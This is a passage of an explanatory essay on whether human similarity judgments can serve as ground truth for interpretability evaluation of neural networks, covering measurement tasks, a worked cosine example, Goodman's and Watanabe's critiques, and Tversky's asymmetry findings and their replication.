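# Human similarity judgments as ground truth in interpretability evaluation

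## What does it mean to use similarity judgments as ground truth?

Similarity judgments are people's answers to questions about how alike things are. A psychologist might ask people to rate how alike a cat and a dog are on a scale from 0 to 10, or show them three photographs and ask which is the odd one out. Psychologists have collected such answers since the 1950s to infer how people organise what they know. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network has learned, now compute which things a network represents as alike and check whether people judge those things to be alike too. The human answers serve as ground truth, meaning that the evaluation treats them as correct and scores the network against them.

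### Embeddings, features and the need for an outside check

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, with settings that training adjusts automatically. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for the item it is processing, called the item's embedding. An embedding can be read as a point in a space with one dimension per number. These lists are long. In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018), which compared image classifiers with people, two of the networks gave 4,096 numbers per photograph, and no engineer had assigned a meaning to any of them.

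Researchers can, however, compute how the points lie relative to one another. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

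Often researchers want to read a network in smaller pieces. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that someone proposes stands for something: French text, say, or dogs' ears. Single neurons make poor candidates, because a typical neuron responds in many seemingly unrelated contexts, as Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out. Sparse autoencoders are the popular remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Given activity h, it computes a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

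‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

That formula does not measure meaning, so a sparse autoencoder can rebuild a model's activity well from directions that correspond to no concept anyone would recognise. In tests on artificial data, researchers know which directions generated the data and can check whether the autoencoder found them. In a language model, they have no known directions to check against, so a label like "legal disputes" remains a hypothesis about when the feature will respond. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is selected examples that activate the feature.

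People's judgments offer a check from outside the network. Human mental representations are hidden too, but Peterson and his co-authors rely on the premise that any full set of similarities between pairs corresponds to some implicit representation of the items. By comparing representations, researchers hope either to validate one system as a model of another or to find where the two differ (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Getting aligned on representational alignment*). Researchers who ask about similarity also don't have to decide in advance which properties matter, because the person judging picks and weights them, consciously or not (Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2012, *Inverse MDS*). But the researcher then doesn't know which properties the person used.

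### How researchers collect the judgments

In the simplest method, pairwise rating, a person sees two items and rates how similar they are. Peterson and his co-authors used six sets of 120 photographs and a scale from 0 to 10. Each set made 7,140 pairs, so ten ratings per pair came to 428,400 ratings in total. People tire in long sessions, and their standards drift because they can no longer see their earlier answers. They also use the scale differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8.

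People don't need a rating scale if they only have to choose between two items. In the target task, a person sees a reference item and two others and picks the one more similar to the reference. The answer shows which item is more similar, but not by how much. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) draws on a version with words, in which 1,322 raters decided which of two terms was more similar to an anchor term, over 2,555 triplets.

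In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. This choice identifies the most similar pair but doesn't show how the other two pairs compare. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the task doesn't require people to interpret a scale in the same way, or even to have conscious access to how similar two things seem. The answer is obvious for some triplets (cat, dog, candelabra) but not for others (knife, table, candelabra).

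The drawback is the number of triplets needed. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, studied 1,854 kinds of object, and a complete set would require 1.06 billion judgments. They collected 4.70 million from 12,340 people, under half a percent of the total, and fitted a statistical model that predicts the choices by placing each object on 66 dimensions. The "human similarity" of two objects in a table built this way is therefore the model's estimate rather than a person's answer.

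Ranking produces more data per trial. A person orders several items by their similarity to a reference, and the order implies a choice between every pair of items, so ranking eight items yields 28 choices. According to *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023), this conversion is valid only if each implied choice does not depend on which other items are shown.

Arranging pictures on a screen is quicker still. People drag similar pictures close together, and the computer records the distances. In *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, participants arranged 36 objects per trial, which gives 630 distances at once. But a flat screen has only two dimensions, and people may need more to show all the similarities they see. To address this, Kriegeskorte and Mur started with all the items and then presented smaller groups, especially of items that participants had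 placed close together. Participants spread each group over the whole screen, and an algorithm combined the relative distances from all the trials into one table.

The workload for a full set of n items, with one judge and each question asked once, differs enormously between tasks:

| Task | What one answer records | Full set for n items | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | A number for one pair | n(n−1)/2 ratings | 45 | 4,950 |
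| Choice against a target | Which of two items is more like the target | n(n−1)(n−2)/2 choices | 360 | 485,100 |
| Odd one out | Which of three pairs is most alike | n(n−1)(n−2)/6 choices | 120 | 161,700 |
| Ranking against a target | The order of all the other items | n rankings | 10 | 100 |
| Screen arrangement | Distances between all items shown, in two dimensions | 1 arrangement, plus any of smaller groups | 1 | 1 |

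These tasks may not all measure the same thing, so *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them.

### A worked example

Take an orange, a banana, a basketball and a tennis racket. Suppose a network gives them embeddings of just three numbers:

- orange (2, 2, 1), length 3
- banana (0, 4, 3), length 5
- basketball (6, 3, 2), length 7
- racket (1, 0, 0), length 1

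For the orange and the basketball, the products add up to 12 + 6 + 2 = 20, and 20 / (3 × 7) is about 0.95. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the second column below. The human ratings are invented for the example and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Cosine | Rank | Human rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, basketball | 0.95 | 1 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Basketball, racket | 0.86 | 2 | 7.0 | 2 |
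| Orange, banana | 0.73 | 3 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Orange, racket | 0.67 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Banana, basketball | 0.51 | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Banana, racket | 0.00 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |

For the triplet of orange, banana and basketball, the researcher infers the network's odd one out from the three cosines. The largest is 0.95, for the orange and the basketball, so the banana is the odd one out. People rated the orange and the banana as the most similar pair, so their odd one out is the basketball. The four objects form four triplets, and the network's odd one out matches the human one in two of them. Its odd-one-out accuracy is therefore 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

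Representational similarity analysis uses the whole table instead. Neuroscientists proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which spot in a brain scan. The same problem arises when comparing a network with a person's ratings. The method computes a table of similarities (or dissimilarities) between all pairs of items for each system, then correlates the two tables. Most researchers correlate ranks, because a cosine of 0.8 need not correspond to any particular rating. In the example, the ranks differ by 2, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences sum to 10, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(6 × 35) = 0.71. Correlating the raw values (Pearson's correlation) gives 0.63.

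So the same network and ratings produce a respectable correlation and an accuracy of one half. The results also depend on the formula used to compute similarity. Muttenthaler, Dippel and their co-authors used cosines, but *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* and *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* both use the plain dot product, which doesn't divide by the embeddings' lengths. With dot products, the basketball's long embedding raises its similarity to the banana, so the network's odd one out among banana, basketball and racket changes from the banana to the racket, and accuracy in the example falls to one quarter.

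### Three uses

The example shows, on a small scale, how to score a whole space. The researcher takes the embeddings from some layer, compares them with human judgments of the same items, and reports one number for the network or the layer. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), the number is a rank correlation between tables, with no parameters fitted to the human data. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) correlates cosine distances with distances from an arrangement task and adds a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people differ. Researchers can also use the judgments to choose between two rival spaces. For *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, researchers picked 1,424 triplets on which two spaces gave opposite answers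 and had 31 students choose between them. In one triplet, one space put "accordion" nearer to "flute" and the other put it nearer to "geyser".

Testing a single feature requires a different kind of question, commonly intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose took four short passages of text that activate a feature and one that does not, marked some words in each, and asked a judge to find the passage that didn't belong. A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time. If judges do much better, the four passages must share something that people can see. The network's activity determines which passage is the intruder, and the people's success rate becomes the feature's score. People still set the standard, because Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a human can intuitively understand what it responds to.

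Researchers also use similarity judgments to train or check an automatic measure, which can then judge more items than people have time to. Peterson and his co-authors kept a network's embeddings and learned one weight per dimension, choosing the weights that best reproduced the human ratings. The similarity of items i and j became the sum over k of w_k f_ik f_jk, where f_ik is the k-th number in the embedding of item i. *AlignFace* (2026) asked people "which face is more similar to the reference" and built a face-similarity measure from the answers. Human judgments can also check a measure without being used to fit it. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation "the gold standard for interpretability" and accept a language model as a judge only to the extent that its scores agree with people's. A flaw in the judgments does more damage in training than in scoring, because the measure learns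 the flaw and repeats it on every new item.

### What these uses take for granted

An orange and a basketball are similar in shape but not in use. A table of similarities has only one cell per pair, so whoever fills it in assumes that each pair has a single similarity. Some researchers deal with this by specifying the aspect in which people should compare the items. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* reports an odd-one-out task on 190 objects, with separate instructions for appearance, concept and context. Without such an instruction, each cell reflects whatever mixture of aspects people happened to use.

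The table also assumes that the order of comparison makes no difference. This is true of the network's cosine similarities, since x · y equals y · x, but it may not be true of human judgments. Kriegeskorte and Mur cite the finding that people may judge Korea more similar to China than China to Korea. Amos Tversky's contrast model, which calculates similarity from shared and unshared attributes, allows for this asymmetry. A table of n(n−1)/2 ratings can't record it, because it covers each pair in only one order.

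Using similarity judgments as ground truth also assumes that the similarity of two items doesn't depend on the other items shown. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, and dissimilar when it was tin. The standard response is to average over many third items and define similarity as the probability that people put the two together. The resulting number still depends on which other items the researcher put in the pool. Kriegeskorte and Mur reply to objections of this kind that a geometric model can account for such effects if the weights of its dimensions change with context. That may well be right about minds, but it doesn't solve the problem for an evaluation that compares human judgments with one fixed cosine per pair.

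Finally, pooling judgments means assuming that the judges share one set of similarities. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* divided the 14,190 triplets of 45 objects into 43 groups of 330 and gave each participant a different group, so the full set of judgments combines answers from many people. In the word study, at least 17 raters judged each triplet, and the majority vote counted as "the human choice". *AlignFace* excluded trials on which 30% to 70% of people chose the same face. An automatic measure built on the remaining trials therefore leaves out the cases that divided the judges.

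## Is there a fact about how similar two things are?

A table of pooled similarity judgments can be correct only if there is a fact about how similar two things are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that there usually isn't one. Philosophers had used similarity to explain why people group things as they do, why they expect the future to be like the past, and what makes a picture a picture of something. Goodman called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". In his view, the statement that two things are similar has no definite content until someone specifies the respect in which they are alike, such as colour, shape or use.

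### Goodman's argument

Goodman found that the obvious definitions of similarity all fail. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. Requiring two things to share all their properties would mean that no two things are similar. A third definition says that a and b are more alike than c and d if a and b share more properties. Goodman argued that this fails too, because if every property counts, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. The remaining option is to weight properties by importance, which shifts with context and interest.

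His example is luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander notices the shape, size and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. The same is true of three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with red dye in it. The plain water looks more like the acid, but to someone who is thirsty it is more like the dyed water.

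A concept can be relative and still be useful. Physicists talk about motion, although things move only relative to a frame of reference. Goodman accepted the comparison but thought similarity had a further problem. Naming a frame of reference completes a statement about motion, but naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. For example, "These bags are similar in weighing 20 kilos" means only that both bags weigh 20 kilos.

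Goodman thought that people can legitimately order even simple qualities such as pitch, which vary along one dimension, in more than one way. To show this, he thought it was enough to ask whether middle C is more like the C above it or the D next to it. He did allow that if several laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of some quality, researchers may adopt distance on the map as a standard measure of similarity. But they can't validate the map against everyday judgments, because everyday conditions change too often to supply a criterion. He wrote that the laboratory results "create rather than reflect" a measure of similarity. Even good maps of colour and of shape wouldn't determine how alike two objects are overall, because the relative weight of colour and shape keeps changing.

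If Goodman is right, there is no fact about how similar two things are overall, so a procedure for collecting human ratings can't get it right or wrong. A network's score against those ratings then measures only how well the network matches the procedure's results.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, gave the best-known proof that counting shared properties can't show that some things are more alike than others. It is called the "ugly duckling theorem" because, if every property counts equally, the ugly duckling is as similar to an ordinary duckling as two ordinary ducklings are to each other.

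We can prove it with three objects, such as an orange, a banana and a basketball. We treat a property as the class of things that have it. Each object is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes: one with no members, three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. Two objects share a property if both are in its class.

| Pair | Classes that contain both | Number shared | A property that picks out just this pair |
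|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, banana | {orange, banana} and {all three} | 2 | Being a fruit |
| Orange, basketball | {orange, basketball} and {all three} | 2 | Being round |
| Banana, basketball | {banana, basketball} and {all three} | 2 | Having an English name that starts with b |

Every pair shares exactly two of the eight classes, and more objects don't help. With n objects there are 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Counting differences is no better, because for every pair exactly half of all the classes contain one object without the other. (Goodman gives the total for three objects as seven, since he ignores the empty class.)

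To break the tie, some classes have to count for more than others. If each class has a weight w, the similarity of the orange and the banana is w(fruit) + w(all three). The last term is the same for every pair, so the ranking depends only on the weights of "fruit", "round" and "starts with b". With weights of 5, 3 and 0, the orange is more similar to the banana than to the basketball. A child who wants something to roll across the floor might use 1, 5 and 0, which makes the same orange more similar to the basketball.

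An obvious objection is that "starts with b" shouldn't be on the list. The proof assumes that a property is just the class of things that have it, and that every class is a property. Philosophers can reject both assumptions. Having a heart and having kidneys might be different properties even if exactly the same animals have both. Goodman thought it hopeless to count properties in that finer sense, because they are so hard to tell apart. Counting only the natural or important classes does break the tie between pairs, but this is itself a weighting, with 1 for the favoured classes and 0 for the rest. So the theorem proves that anyone who ranks pairs by shared properties has used weights. It doesn't show where the weights came from or prove that similarity is unreal.

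A network's similarities also depend on weights, and Peterson and his co-authors adjusted only those weights to fit a network to human ratings. Two systems could therefore agree about every property of every object and still disagree about which objects are alike.

### Where the weights come from

Three years before Goodman's essay, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had suggested in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that a standard of similarity is in some sense innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. "Without some such prior spacing of qualities," Quine wrote, "we could never acquire a habit", because all stimuli would be equally alike, as in the ugly duckling theorem. Insofar as the innate spacing fits the regularities of nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed, he thought it was presumably a product of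 natural selection.

On this account the weights aren't arbitrary, and it isn't surprising if strangers give similar ratings. But the weights depend on the animal doing the judging, and Quine expected people to move beyond them. A person's sense of similarity changes with age, the person acquires new senses of similarity, and scientists eventually adopt standards that depend on theory. A dolphin looks like a shark, but a zoologist groups it with the cow. An evaluation that treated the untrained judgment as correct would give a network a lower score for grouping animals as a zoologist does.

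In *Respects for Similarity*, the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) doubted that any fixed set of distances between things could explain much of how people judge similarity, because similarity changes with experience, context and the time available to judge. They proposed that the process of comparing two things determines the respects in which people judge them similar. People try to line up the parts of the two things, carry properties over from one to the other, and base their answer on what matches. Medin and colleagues supported this with three experiments on students at the University of Michigan.

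In the experiment with drawings, 24 students saw two pictures at a time and typed what the pictures had in common and how they differed. One ambiguous picture could show an object with three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump at one end counted as a prong. Some students saw it next to an object with exactly three prongs, and others next to one with exactly four. They tended to describe the ambiguous picture to match its neighbour. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous picture fitted the neighbour and 4.86 fitted the rival reading. The tendency was weaker but still present when students listed differences (7.20 against 4.76), though one might expect that task to make them describe the pictures as less alike. For four sets with no ambiguity, students mostly mentioned properties that distinguished the two pictures, so a general tendency to find things alike doesn't fully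 explain the result.

Another 36 students rated pairs of words, such as "doctors" and "engineers", and listed what the two had in common. Where two independent scorers agreed, 368 of the listed properties were more typical of the item that came second in the question, and 312 were more typical of the first. For example, students listed "both are found on farms" more often when comparing dogs to cows than when comparing cows to dogs. This bias towards the second item is modest, and the instructions had told students to consider that item, but follow-up work without the instruction also found the bias.

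The last experiment varied what else was on the screen. Sixty-three students rated the similarity of word pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, sometimes one pair at a time and sometimes with two pairs together that had a word in common. "Black" and "white" scored 2.2 on their own and 4.0 when "red" was also shown. Students rated "sunrise" less similar to "sunset" than to "sunbeam" when they saw the pairs separately (4.6 against 5.2), but more similar when they saw all three words (6.4 against 5.7). Full reversals like this occurred in only 4 of the 38 sets of words, and Medin and colleagues admit they hadn't predicted the exact pattern.

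They conclude that similarity varies in an orderly way, because the two things compared constrain each other. They have a good answer to the charge of redundancy as well. Goodman treats similarity as sameness in one named respect, but people usually combine many respects, and a list of respects doesn't contain the rule for combining them. Leaving the respects open can even be useful. Someone who hears that quaggas are similar to zebras can guess that quaggas have hooves before anyone has mentioned hooves. (Medin and colleagues offer this as an intuition, without data.)

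This defence creates a serious problem for anyone who wants a table of correct answers. If people work out the relevant properties while comparing two things, the pair has no similarity score before the comparison. Medin and colleagues concede that where goals and theories determine the respects in which things are compared, those goals and theories provide the explanation.

Philosophers who defend similarity have replied that it can depend on context without being vague, because a theory can be exact about similarity in each context. For example, Tversky's contrast model can use a separate scale for each context C, so that s(a, b) becomes s_C(a, b). Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces uses geometry instead. It has separate spaces for qualities such as colour, shape and taste, and the context determines which spaces matter and how far their axes are stretched. In either theory,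 the pilot and the passengers can each have a precise answer about how similar two pieces of luggage are.

This answers Goodman's complaint that similarity is too slippery to define, and it avoids the ugly duckling result because the context determines which classes count. But it gives up on context-free similarity, and it doesn't explain how a context sets the weights. Its defenders argue only that nothing rules out such an explanation in principle. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues, in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, express the same hope for psychology, which is that understanding the contextual factors would explain why similarity seems to vary arbitrarily.

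### Do similarity judgments reveal concepts?

Quine traces the weights to the people judging, and so do Medin and colleagues. That may be enough for a researcher studying people's concepts, as long as people put things in the same category because they find them similar. The psychologist Lance Rips called this assumption the resemblance theory, and in 1989 he published experimental evidence against it. Medin and colleagues describe one experiment in which he told people to imagine a three-inch object and asked about a quarter (the US coin) and a pizza. People thought the object was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza.

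This is probably because pizzas come in many sizes and quarters don't. As a made-up example, suppose quarters average 1 inch across with a standard deviation of 0.01, and pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3. The object differs from the average quarter by 2 inches and from the average pizza by 9, so it is closer in size to the quarter. But it is 200 standard deviations from the average quarter and only 3 from the average pizza. People familiar with quarters and pizzas know how much each can vary, and a single distance between two points doesn't include that information. Medin and colleagues also cite studies in which children as young as four based their inferences about things on category membership rather than appearance.

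One reply is that Rips had only physical resemblance in mind, and that the object may resemble a pizza in some more abstract way, such as having no official size. Rips anticipated this and argued that if any abstract resemblance will do, the resemblance theory no longer constrains anything, because someone can always find a resemblance to fit the category. Medin and colleagues answer that the process of comparison still limits which resemblances people find. They report a further experiment in which one group of people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than sharks. Another group had to place Dobermans with either {boar, lion, shark} or {boar, lion, raccoon}, and chose the set with the shark. Medin and colleagues think the shark makes ferocity stand out as something all the animals in its set share.

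That explanation is plausible, though it is the kind one can come up with after seeing the result, and they call the role of comparison in categorisation an open question. If it is right, it supports the theory of similarity more than it supports relying on a table of ratings. The boar and the lion are in both groups, so adding up the pairwise similarities would have put the Doberman with the raccoon. Only people who could see the whole group picked out ferocity. In *The role of similarity in categorization*, Goldstone argues that similarity can be constrained and sophisticated enough to give at least a partial account of many categories, which seems about right. Pairwise judgments are evidence about concepts, but a researcher can't infer the concepts directly from them.

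Every pair in a group of items can also be similar without the whole group sharing a property. Goodman illustrated this with three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs have a colour in common, but no colour is common to all three. A researcher who infers that one concept covers three items because they are all similar to one another could therefore be wrong. People can also put two nearly indistinguishable items in different categories, such as two shades on either side of the boundary between blue and green.

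### Resemblance, concepts and ease of understanding

Evaluators might use similarity judgments as a proxy for resemblance in the world, for the concepts people hold, or for what people can readily understand. The arguments against similarity weaken some of these uses more than others.

The case for treating human similarity judgments as ground truth is weakest when they are taken to measure resemblance in the world. Goodman's argument and the ugly duckling theorem both imply that objects have no overall degree of resemblance until someone weights their properties, and nothing in the objects determines the weights. There can be a fact about whether two things are alike in a specified respect, such as whether two bags weigh the same, but scales measure that better than a panel of judges does. A difference between a network's overall similarity scores and people's judgments therefore doesn't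 by itself show that the network is wrong about the world.

Goodman's argument matters much less for the concepts people hold, because the weights people use are facts about people that a psychologist can study, whether or not they correspond to anything in nature. But Rips's pizza example shows that people can rate a pair one way and classify it another, and the experiments of Medin and colleagues suggest that the properties people use may depend on the comparison they have just been asked to make. Someone who wants to know people's categories would do better to have them sort or name the items as well, and to treat any mismatch between those results and the ratings as a finding about the judges before concluding that the network is wrong.

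What people can readily understand is the safest of the three. If judges can spot the intruder in a set of passages, they have found a difference they can use, whether or not they chose in advance how to compare the passages and whether or not the difference matches any division in nature. The risk is that people find resemblances so easily that they will often see something in common among the items that activate a feature, and it may not be what the network is responding to. In the experiment with drawings, the students' lists of similarities contained an average of 4.86 metaphors per set, such as combs, forks and teeth, that didn't appear in their lists of differences. The lists of differences contained an average of only 0.90 that didn't appear in the lists of similarities.

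## Does the direction of comparison matter?

People may give different answers when asked how similar North Korea is to China and how similar China is to North Korea. If they do, no single number for the pair can match both answers. Tversky argued in the 1970s that people's answers do differ, and many psychologists concluded that similarity itself is asymmetric. Later experiments found that the effect on ratings is small and hard to reproduce.

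### Three rules for distances

When researchers treat items as points in a space, they take a larger distance to mean less similarity. Any distance d obeys three rules:

- Minimality: the distance from an item to itself is zero, and no distance is smaller, so d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0.
- Symmetry: the distance is the same in both directions, so d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going straight there, so d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c).

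Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three metric axioms. Minimality implies that every item is equally similar to itself. But when people judge whether two stimuli are the same, they recognise some identical pairs more reliably than others. In some recognition experiments, people mistook an item for a different one more often than they identified it correctly. These results count against minimality only if how often people confuse two things measures how similar they are.

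Tversky's example against the triangle inequality comes from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Tversky didn't consider this a refutation, because ratings have no natural zero, so a constant can be added to all of them. For example, dissimilarities rated 2, 3 and 10 violate the inequality because 2 + 3 is less than 10, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 8 and 15, which satisfy it. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, points out that the constant can be large compared with the dissimilarities themselves, which makes this defence less plausible. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, offer a more principled defence by describing a true distance that still reflects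 similarity but doesn't add up along a line as distances in ordinary space do.

The usual similarity measures for networks can break these two rules as well. If three embeddings point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 minus the cosine is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair, which violates the triangle inequality. With dot products, the orange in the earlier worked example is more similar to the basketball (20) than to itself (9). But both measures are symmetric, so neither can reproduce an asymmetry in human judgments.

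### The contrast model

In Tversky's contrast model, an item is a set of attributes rather than a point. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B is the set of attributes that both items have, A − B the set that only a has, and B − A the set that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of attributes is. Tversky showed with sets of faces and countries that this salience can change with the other items on display. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more. Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about the order of people's judgments. One assumption is that two items become more similar when they gain a shared attribute or lose an unshared one.

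As an invented example, suppose that the attributes North Korea and China share have a salience of 5, North Korea's own attributes have 2, and China's own have 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

S(North Korea, China) = 5 − (0.5 × 2) − (0.2 × 6) = 2.8

S(China, North Korea) = 5 − (0.5 × 6) − (0.2 × 2) = 1.6

The results differ because α is larger than β. According to Tversky, people focus on the first item in the question, so its unshared attributes count for more. The gap between the two directions is (α − β) × [f(B − A) − f(A − B)], which here is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The less prominent item should therefore be more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. For example, a toy train is quite similar to a real train, but a real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many attributes that the toy lacks.

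The gap disappears if the attributes unique to one item are as salient as those unique to the other. It also disappears if α equals β. Tversky expected this when people are asked how similar two things are *to each other*, because this wording gives them no reason to focus on one more than the other.

### How large is the asymmetry in ratings?

In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries, such as the USA and Mexico. They first checked that people agreed about which country in each pair was more prominent. Then 69 students chose between two statements, "p is similar to q" and "q is similar to p". For every pair, most chose the statement that put the more prominent country second. For example, 66 of the 69 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse.

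Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. Similarity ratings were 0.42 points higher on average when the less prominent country came first. The difference was statistically significant across both pairs (t = 2.92) and people (t = 2.99). For China and North Korea, the ratings were about 14.2 with North Korea first and 13.1 with China first. Two smaller groups, of 23 students each, rated how *different* the countries were, and gave ratings 0.63 points higher when the prominent country came first. A similar experiment on geometric figures found a gap of 0.56 in similarity.

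So the preference for one wording was overwhelming, while the effect on ratings was about 2% of the scale's range.

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend this finding but couldn't reproduce it. Their first experiment used 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals. Forty people judged which country was larger or more populous and which animal was bigger or more ferocious, and they largely agreed. Another 84 students rated similarity from 1 to 9, each in one direction only. Some students saw only countries and animals, while others saw them mixed with pairs of tools, toys and other things, because a uniform list might help people settle on a few attributes. Neither list produced an asymmetry, even for five country pairs that Tversky had also used. Asking about similarity "with respect to size" didn't produce one either.

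Their second experiment used 30 pairs of words, such as zebra and skunk, and 261 students. Among students who rated similarity and also listed attributes, the average rating was 5.08 with the more prominent item first and 5.06 with it second, a tiny difference opposite to the predicted direction. Students who only gave ratings averaged 4.60 and 4.54, also opposite to the prediction. Prominence was less clear-cut than in Tversky and Gati's work, as an average of 70% of people agreed on the more prominent item, compared with 92%. Three measures of prominence together explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in the similarity asymmetries.

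The direction of comparison affected the lists, but this effect didn't carry over into the ratings. Students judging similarity listed more unshared attributes for the first item than for the second (57.1 against 51.1 on average), as one would expect if they were focusing on the first. The shared attributes didn't reliably lean towards the second item, although they had in the earlier experiment by Medin and colleagues.

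An asymmetry did appear when each person rated a pair in one direction and then immediately in the other. For 12 pairs with clear differences in prominence, similarity ratings averaged 4.22 with the more prominent item second and 3.97 with it first. The effect was in the predicted direction for 9 of the 12 pairs. Difference ratings showed the opposite pattern, as predicted, averaging 5.66 with the more prominent item second and 5.84 with it first.

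The table gives the gap in similarity ratings, with a positive number meaning that similarity was higher when the more prominent item came second.

| Experiment | Orders each person saw | Gap in points | Share of scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | One | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Tversky and Gati, figures | One | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries, uniform list | One | 0.09 | 1.1% |
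| Aguilar and Medin, animals, uniform list | One | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries, mixed list | One | −0.04 | −0.5% |
| Aguilar and Medin, animals, mixed list | One | 0.07 | 0.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, words, with attribute lists | One | −0.02 | −0.3% |
| Aguilar and Medin, words, ratings only | One | −0.06 | −0.8% |
| Aguilar and Medin, words, both orders in succession | Both | 0.25 | 3.1% |

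An experiment with 84 students may have missed an effect the size of the one for Tversky and Gati's countries, which would be about 0.18 points on the nine-point scale. A missed effect is a less convincing explanation for the second experiment, which was larger and whose averages differed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The positive result is also open to doubt, because people who see a question and then its reverse may infer that the researcher expects two different answers.

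Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal, who had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. Using the same materials, Aguilar and Medin found a gap of less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically reliable.

"Similarity is asymmetric" is therefore too strong as a general statement about ratings. People have clear preferences about which item to put second, and under some conditions they also give slightly higher ratings when the items are in that order. Tversky himself thought symmetry held in many contexts and was a "useful approximation" in many others.

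He had evidence from other tasks too. In one, 32 people saw two block letters in quick succession and said whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. When the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% when the standard was part of the other letter. The gap is larger here, and a preference for one wording can't explain it. But mistaking one letter for another in a brief flash is very different from judging how alike two countries are.

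### Does asymmetry rule out distances?

Even a reliable asymmetry in ratings wouldn't show that people lack a symmetric sense of similarity. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetries often reflect properties of individual items. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives the general model that Nosofsky reviewed:

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)]

Here p(i, j) is the similarity people report when they compare i to j, and s(i, j) is an underlying similarity that is the same in both directions. r(i) is the bias of the item in first place, c(j) is the bias of the item in second place, and F is any increasing function. People will rate the two countries as more similar with China second if moving from first place to second raises China's bias more than it raises the other country's.

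Tversky's model has this form if the salience of separate attributes adds up. In that case f(A − B) equals f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the contrast model becomes

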